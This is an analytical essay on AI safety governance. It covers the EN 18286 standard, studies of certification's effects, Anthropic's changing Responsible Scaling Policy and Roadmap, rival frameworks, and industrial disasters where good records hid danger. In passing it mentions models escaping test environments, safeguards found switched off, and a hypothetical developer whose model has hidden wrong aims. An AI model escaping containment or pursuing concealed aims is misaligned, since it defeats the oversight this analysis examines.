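The new standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), to national standards bodies in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European standards bodies adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Once the Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

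The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postpones the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, including the duty that EN 18286 supports. Companies can therefore adopt the standard before they have to comply with that duty.

EN 18286 only partly fills the gap for frontier developers. The Commission's request for standards left out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which have a voluntary code of practice instead. The standard can apply when someone builds one of these models into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, but it isn't aimed at catastrophic risks from the model itself.

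Its objectives come from a law, so a company can't avoid them by redefining them. The Joint Research Centre also wanted companies to show through tests, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their safeguards work. But it accepted that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every system. Companies will therefore still set some of the thresholds themselves.

### Studies of certified firms

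Certification might make firms safer in practice, regardless of how the standards are worded. To find out, researchers have to separate any effect of certification from the possibility that safer firms are more likely to seek it.

In a hypothetical example, certified workplaces have 3 injuries a year for every 100 workers and other workplaces have 5. The certified workplaces had 3.75 before they applied, and the rate at the others has not changed. Of the current difference of 2, 1.25 existed before they applied, so certification explains at most 0.75, a 20% cut in the certified workplaces' injury rate.

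A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the whole difference. A government considering compulsory certification can count only on the 0.75, and even that is optimistic if reluctant firms take the standard less seriously than volunteers. Once every firm is certified, buyers can no longer use certification to identify the safer ones.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied ISO 14001 using clean-air compliance records from about 3,700 American facilities. Their statistical model allowed for the possibility that facilities that joined ISO 14001 already differed from those that did not. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, by combining certifiers' records with federal injury data. They compared workplaces that obtained a certificate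 with similar ones that did not, before and after certification.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, doubted that all facilities certified to ISO 14001 follow it. They asked certified facilities how well they had implemented the standard and compared the answers with environmental performance data.

The other studies are about Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry set up in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal gas disaster. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, but in the period studied they did not need an outside body to certify that they did. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 and compared each one's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

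Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied roughly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for firms choosing whether to join the programme, they predicted each firm's membership from the characteristics of its other plants. They reasoned that a firm's troubles elsewhere may push it to join without directly affecting emissions at the plant being studied. They examined accidents in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*.

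| Study and harm | Were the firms that joined already safer? | Did joining make them safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues: injuries and illness | Yes | Yes, about 20% fewer cases |
| Potoski and Prakash: breaches of clean-air law | Allowed for in the model | Yes, less time out of compliance |
| Aravind and Christmann: environmental performance | Not the main question | Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than those that didn't |
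| King and Lenox: toxic emissions | No, they were dirtier | No, members improved more slowly, if anything |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger: toxic emissions | Allowed for in the model | No, about 16% more pollution than at comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran: accidents | Allowed for in the model | Yes, about 69% fewer |

### Why the results differ

The two schemes attracted opposite kinds of firms. Workplaces with few injuries sought OHSAS 18001 certificates, perhaps because they expected to pass easily and wanted customers to know about their safety records. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their size and industry would predict. These firms had more to gain from sharing in a good reputation, and they could join without passing an audit. A promise that is easy to make may mostly attract firms that need a better reputation, but a certificate that is hard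 for bad firms to get can be informative even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

Auditing is the obvious explanation for the second question. ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 had outside auditors, unlike Responsible Care. The pollution results fit this well. The 16% increase is large, given that the average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. King and Lenox also stressed the lack of sanctions, which let members benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

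But auditing can't be the whole explanation, because accidents fell sharply among the same unaudited firms. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. This may also help explain the injury results, since employers bear part of the cost of injuries. Firms may apply a management system most seriously where it protects them, which is close to the European complaint about ISO/IEC 42001.

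Aravind and Christmann also found that a certificate doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the standard between audits. An average effect can hide the difference between facilities that changed how they work and those that mainly prepared for the auditor. A reader who sees only the certificates can't tell the two groups apart.

ISO 14001 requires a commitment to obey the law, and Potoski and Prakash measured whether facilities obeyed it. A certified plant that stayed just within its legal limit would count as a success in their study even if it polluted more than the year before.

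An AI catastrophe would hurt the developer, as an explosion would hurt a chemical company, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Outside audits and real sanctions would probably help. The White House accord is so far close to a promise with neither, which makes it similar to early Responsible Care.

### From injuries to catastrophes

These studies support a weaker version of the fourth premise, that firms which adopt a management system and really use it often cause less of some kinds of harm. They don't show that these firms keep improving. The 20% fall in injuries is an average difference after certification, not a further fall every year. If ISO certification had the same effect on Developer A, it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe this year from 10% to 8%, whereas A wants credit for halving that chance every year.

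Even that calculation assumes that catastrophes respond to certification as injuries do, and nobody can test this directly because detecting a 20% reduction takes many events. With two groups of equal size and the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 350 injuries in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. At 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, 7,000 workers in each group would be enough for a one-year study.

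For developers as dangerous as A, each group would need 3,500 years of operation, combined across its companies. If three of the accord's six companies had certificates and three did not, the comparison would take more than a thousand years. For developers as safe as B, it would take a hundred times longer.

Researchers can get results sooner by counting a more common event, if it has the same causes as the catastrophe, but often it doesn't. A firm can prevent most cuts and falls with better training and still have a badly designed pressure vessel. Hewlett-Packard had a milder version of this problem with its software defects.

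The accident study is the most encouraging of the six for this purpose. Industrial accidents are far rarer than minor injuries, and their causes are more like those of a catastrophe, yet there were enough to count across roughly 3,000 plants. Frontier AI has no comparably large group of developers, but it does have near misses, such as models getting out of test environments and safeguards found switched off. The number of days before anyone notices them can also be counted.

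An auditor could count near misses at certified and uncertified developers, and might learn within a few years whether certification reduces them. The answer would be rough because there are so few companies, and developers would have to report even the embarrassing near misses. Counting near misses would not measure the danger at Developer C, whose model has the wrong aims and might give no warning before causing a catastrophe.

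## Responsible scaling commitments and published safety goals

A developer with an ISO certificate can choose its own limit on risk and accept whatever risk remains. Frontier developers' first policies promising to manage catastrophic risk were stricter. Anthropic published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Such policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

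### A promise about level

The original policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic described a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It set out the safeguards that a model with this capability would need.
3. It tested its models at regular intervals to see whether any was approaching the threshold.
4. If a model got there before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development or deployment until they were.

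Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

This commitment concerns the safety level. If Developer A had made it and then crossed a threshold without the safeguards, A would have had to stop, even though its risk was halving every year. Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable" risk, so an outsider could check whether the safeguards were in place but not whether the risk was low enough.

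The promise was also less firm than it sounded because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, provided it also pressed the US government to act.

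### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic could also change the policy itself, and it has done so often.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets capability thresholds, required safeguards and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
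| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to design the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3, the safeguards for models that could help make weapons |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; confirms that Anthropic may still pause if it sees fit |
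| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research again; lets Anthropic limit the full Risk Report to 200 employees |

Some of these changes followed a failure to comply. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which is plausible. Anthropic then doubled the time allowed in the new version, arguing that rushing made evaluations worse.

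The insider exemption is more awkward. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may well be right, but Anthropic introduced the exemption in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into force. A standard is not very fixed if a company can relax it just before having to meet it.

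The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Steady progress therefore doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI. There is a reasonable argument for excluding it, since the threshold is meant to catch a runaway process. But an auditor comparing 2025 with 2026 would need to know which definition applied in each year.

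### What version 3 promises

The February rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists both for four kinds of danger: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in sensitive settings, and automated research.

For known weapons, Anthropic still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards. This promise sets a minimum safety level, though a modest one. Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite didn't lower any existing safeguard.

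The two columns differ much more for automated research, where the recommendation describes a level of safety and Anthropic's own plan describes work it will do. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive, is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its models. Its own plan is to finish some ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at attacking its own filters, and publish the findings with an outside review.

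Anthropic writes that its old policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, but that it "cannot commit" unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations. Risk Reports must still assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it, but the new policy sets no fixed ceiling on that risk.

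### The Roadmap's record in 2026

Much of the plan depends on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". The Roadmap is the closest thing in frontier AI to a trajectory certificate, except that the company issues it to itself. Readers can follow each goal through the year by comparing the current list with Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive that preserves the original wording.

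| Goal | Target date | Outcome, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed; two begun |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; follow-up goal dropped |
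| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Completed; recorded on 8 July |
| Find holes in weapons filters better than bug bounties do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open in October |
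| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open in October |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open in October |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open in October |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open in October; two areas added |

Anthropic's record is good by the standards of corporate promises. It met most of the goals that came due, finished one almost three months early, and published its reasons when it changed course. It also keeps an archive that lets outsiders compare its old wording with the new, which few companies do.

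Anthropic's data retention goal was to write an internal report and then, within six weeks, either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't set one. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, saying that a major project was already under way and didn't need a public deadline. Anthropic had kept its promise, but its decision left outsiders without a date by which to judge the project.

On the same day, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the plan for a secure research environment so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes, though it had done little work on physical security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The postponement looks sensible, and a rigid commitment might have prevented it.

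The retired goal was to check systematically that training and behaviour followed Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its models to behave. In February, Anthropic was moderately confident of achieving most of this. By October, it had kept the document public and used it in its alignment tests, but had challenged its own arguments less thoroughly than intended. It had also checked a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. The Roadmap now contains no dated goal for alignment, only a continuing promise to keep the public Constitution up to date. The lack of an alignment goal is worse than a late goal in another area, because Developer C's undetectable hazard would be in alignment.

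Nearly all of the goals are tasks, such as beginning two projects, writing a report, or publishing a proposal. The main exception is the red-teaming comparison, which measured Anthropic's skill at attacking its filters. None of the goals is to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a stated amount, so a developer could complete every item in the table while its hazard rate rose.

### Who checks the record

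Anthropic judged the outcome of every goal itself, including the red-teaming one. The policy does require Anthropic to commission a third party roughly once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but it limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that the company has a Responsible Scaling Officer, that staff can report violations anonymously and that a Risk Report came out on time, whether the report found the risk to be high or low.

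Reviews of the Risk Reports themselves go further, with the reviewer assessing the reasoning, stating any disagreements and recommending ways to reduce the risk. Such a review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, but they can't block a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

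### The threshold arrives before the safeguards

In the Roadmap, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have finished most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it announced in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the prospectus and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic was uncertain, but did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Five days before the announcement, METR had written that July's models might already have crossed it.

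On 10 November, the deadline for monitoring all critical development was still nearly two months away, and the deadline for the list of security improvements was almost eight months away. The original policy would have delayed future models until their safeguards were ready, unless Anthropic invoked the escape clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic pursues the goals without delaying the next model until they are met, so it has broken no promise. It had planned to stay ahead of the danger, but a fairly small forecasting error was enough to disrupt that plan.

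On 26 October, Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. Forecasts are a sensible response to late data, but as Zinner points out, readers can't see enough of the forecasts to assess them.

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also plans an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before using that model to help build better ones.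 It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic has therefore paused despite giving up its commitment to do so, and this put it at some disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This should count in Anthropic's favour. But the company decides when a voluntary pause ends, and the public has no standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

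### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

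Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made a different argument, which would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. He thinks these policies are most useful for getting a company to do difficult work. Making filters hard to bypass took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it wouldn't have happened without a policy requiring it. In his view this depends on the goal being within reach. The next set of safeguards, which included protecting models from theft by states, looked so far beyond what Anthropic could do in two years that the requirement produced little urgency. Staff could try long shots or carry on with ordinary improvements. He also worries that the old policy drew effort towards a few prominent defences against theft and away from dull, basic security. (He thinks it distorted the company's assessments of risk as well, a problem of incentives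 considered later.)

Karnofsky's success story comes from the old policy, however. Anthropic prioritized the filters when it had said that a dangerous model could not go ahead without them, so the example supports a required level at least as well as it supports voluntary goals. Karnofsky answers that embarrassment is enough, because companies work hard to avoid falling short of a standard they have publicly linked with safety. The Roadmap's first year offers some support for this. But retiring the alignment goal caused little visible embarrassment, and the filters were off for contractors for eleven months despite their priority.

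Karnofsky's other point, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could spend years unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place because it could no longer show that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, after much work including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that paused in this position would have trouble persuading rivals or governments that the danger was real, so the pause might achieve very little.

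### The case against

Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old commitment, Anthropic would have had to either pause, which would have been a credible sign of danger, or break its promise, which would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends deployment won't have the same effect.

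They are less alarmed than other critics, partly because they always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they raise three further problems. Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, so some now trust it less. Companies that copied the first policy may copy the retreat without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. And Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compare to grading its own homework. They suggest some firmer promises that would burden Anthropic little, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals, or requiring the board's approval before it deploys especially capable models.

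Their first reaction was negative, but it softened as they came to think that the Roadmap and Risk Reports add significant value, and that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. They say that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. The complaint about broken promises is separate from whether the new policy is wiser, since a better-designed Roadmap doesn't compensate someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop.

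Williams and Freund are right about honesty. If Anthropic was never going to pause, it is better that everybody knows. But this shows only that the old promise was worth less than people thought, not that the new goals are a good substitute for a limit on risk. Outsiders now have less assurance about the level of danger than they believed they had in 2025.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to that from its rivals, is central to version 3.4 because a developer can use it to justify a high absolute risk.

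Suppose that five developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does so is 14.1%. A sixth developer with the same 3% chance raises the total to 16.7%, an increase of 2.6 percentage points. Each of the six could truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without it, even though together they impose a risk of one in six.

The marginal figure can be even smaller for misuse. If a terrorist could get the same help from any of six models, removing one changes almost nothing, so each developer's marginal risk is close to zero. A certifier who assessed each company's marginal risk separately could approve all six, even though the danger would largely disappear if they all improved their filters.

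The argument works less well for loss of control. A rival's badly aligned model doesn't make a developer's own model any less likely to escape. In the first example, the newcomer's marginal risk was nearly as large as its absolute risk, and it looked small only in comparison with the other developers' risk.

A careful developer could still claim that its presence makes other developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices and other companies adopt the same practices to compete for staff.

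Suppose the other developers together pose a 10% risk without the careful developer, which poses a 3% risk of its own. The careful developer's influence would lower the total risk only if it cut the others' risk below about 7.2%, a reduction of more than a quarter, because 1 − (0.928 × 0.97) is about 10%. Developer A poses a 10% risk itself, so the total would still be 10% even if its influence eliminated the others' risk.

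Nobody has measured this influence, and it could work in the opposite direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but the anecdotes about recruitment in his essay are thin evidence for an effect that has to be this large.

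Under version 3.4, if Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These conditions would make a dangerous decision more visible, but no level of absolute risk would prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

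The policy also requires Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it must delay until it can do at least as well as they do. Neither situation covers a close race in which only some rivals are careful, which is roughly how Amodei describes the present.

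### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Code

Other developers also allow for their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, a requirement close to Anthropic's original promise.

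OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, slightly better ones would satisfy it.

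Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company makes it generally available only after an internal governance body has judged the argument for its safety adequate. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. The February 2025 version described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might ultimately depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic therefore moved closer to a position DeepMind already held with its rewrite a year later.

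The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code's rule for accepting risk makes no exception for companies whose rivals have weaker safeguards.

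| Framework | Required level | Required improvement | When rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Existing weapons safeguards or better | Public goals, not binding | May continue at high absolute risk, with disclosure and sometimes board approval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adequate safeguards before deployment; halt at "Critical" | No dated goals | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
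| Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Adequate argument for safety before general release | No dated goals | Adoption may depend on others (February version) |
| European Code, July 2025 | Acceptable risk before proceeding | Framework must stay state of the art | No exception |

Unlike the company frameworks, the Code also combines level and improvement. Signatories normally need outside evaluators for a new model, but can do without them if they show that it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model whose risks were acceptable. The comparison is useful because the earlier model's level matters too. Developer A couldn't use last year's dangerous model as its reference merely because this year's was safer.

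Even so, the company first decides for itself what "acceptable" means. It must justify its tiers to the EU's AI Office, which is more than Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind must do under their own frameworks. But the Code sets no maximum chance of catastrophe, so a company could propose Developer A's 12% limit, and the limit would stand unless the AI Office objected.

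## When improvement or certification hid an unsafe level

A developer may wrongly judge its own risk acceptable, and its certificates and record of improvement may make the mistake harder to notice. This has happened in other industries, where investigators and courts later identified the problems that good records did not show.

Evidence of improvement, or a certificate, can hide an unacceptable level of risk under five conditions. Most of the cases below meet more than one.

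| Condition | Why the record looks good | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator is not the hazard | The thing the auditor measures can improve while the danger grows | BP's Texas City refinery, 2005 |
| The certificate covers the management system and not the product | A company can have approved procedures and sell a dangerous product | PIP breast implants, 2002–2010 |
| The baseline was very bad | A large improvement can still end at a bad level | Performance Track, 2000–2009 |
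| Exposure grows faster than safety | Failures per use fall while total failures rise | AI models under test, 2026 |
| The harm is too rare to appear in the record | Years without a disaster are normal even when the danger is high | Deepwater Horizon, 2010; Ali Enterprises, 2012 |

Developer A's chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%, but it started so high that the lower level is still unsafe. Developer C's indicator counts ordinary failures and can't detect wrong aims.

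### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever".

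BP's executives treated an improving injury rate like a safety certificate, though no certificate existed. An injury rate mostly reflects accidents that hurt one person at a time, such as falls. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions is called process safety, and it can get worse while the injury rate improves. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's federal investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), shows that this happened at the refinery. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which dangerous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. In 2004 a burst pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and three workers died in two other accidents. Deaths barely affect a recordable injury rate, because it counts each one as a single case, the same as a broken finger.

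BP had plenty of evidence of how dangerous the refinery was. Its own auditors reported in 2003 that the infrastructure and equipment were in poor condition, though they thought personal safety was strong. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site's business plan of 15 March included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the site told supervisors that their safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

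BP's senior refining executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City. They held back because the injury rate had improved.

BP therefore gave more weight to precise evidence of improvement in something else than to rough evidence about its safety level. Several people could tell that the yearly chance of an explosion was too high, even though nobody at BP could have calculated it. This counts against the first premise in the case for certifying trajectories, which is that nobody can measure the safety level well enough.

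An inspector who looked at the tower's records would also have found the specific danger. In the five years before the explosion, operators had let the liquid rise above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, and the control computer had kept the readings. Managers also knew before the last start-up that the gauge was faulty. But inspectors could still miss the danger. The federal workplace safety regulator had visited the refinery several times in the preceding years, mostly after deaths, without recognising that a catastrophe was likely.

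At the Board's urging, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, agreed that BP had significantly improved personal safety. It found that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable. BP collected some figures on process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied.

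The panel also criticized BP's safety audits, which focused on compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place. Audits against the ISO standards have much the same focus.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). That evening the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil poured into the Gulf for almost three months.

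The seven-year record was genuine, but it was weak evidence even about injuries. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free operation puts the chance of an eighth such year at seven in eight for an observer who knows only that record. It was even weaker evidence about blowouts, which are so rare that most dangerous rigs never have one.

That same day, a test of the seal at the bottom of the well gave the crew better evidence. They lowered the pressure above the seal, and the drill pipe gauge showed pressure that should not have been there. The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig found an explanation for the reading and carried on. An independent engineer with the authority to stop work might have refused to accept that explanation.

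A year later, Transocean told its shareholders that, by its statistical measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in the company's history.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required an approved certifier, known as a notified body, to check PIP's work before it could put the CE mark on its products and sell them in the EU. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 TÜV also certified the implants' design, which specified a medical gel from the supplier Nusil.

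From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with a different gel, a cheap industrial silicone. PIP was not following the quality system or the design that TÜV had approved. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed, and a French court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant, and never audited PIP's business records. France's highest civil court contradicted the last claim, finding in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that the auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The court's version is more embarrassing for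 TÜV, but it is probably more reliable because it draws on what the auditors themselves told criminal investigators.

PIP had deleted its industrial gel purchases from its purchasing database but left the entries for approved gel, which showed that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, so exposure was also growing quickly.

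The court identified two checks that would have exposed the fraud. An unannounced visit would have found the industrial gel, which PIP's employees hid only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

Tracking the harm would have taken much longer to reveal the fraud. TÜV told the court that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants stayed at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about the industry average, and rose only at the end of 2009. If TÜV was right, an auditor who judged PIP by its outcomes would have had no cause for concern through about seven years of fraud.

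### The ruling in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body certifying medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or review the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court added that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

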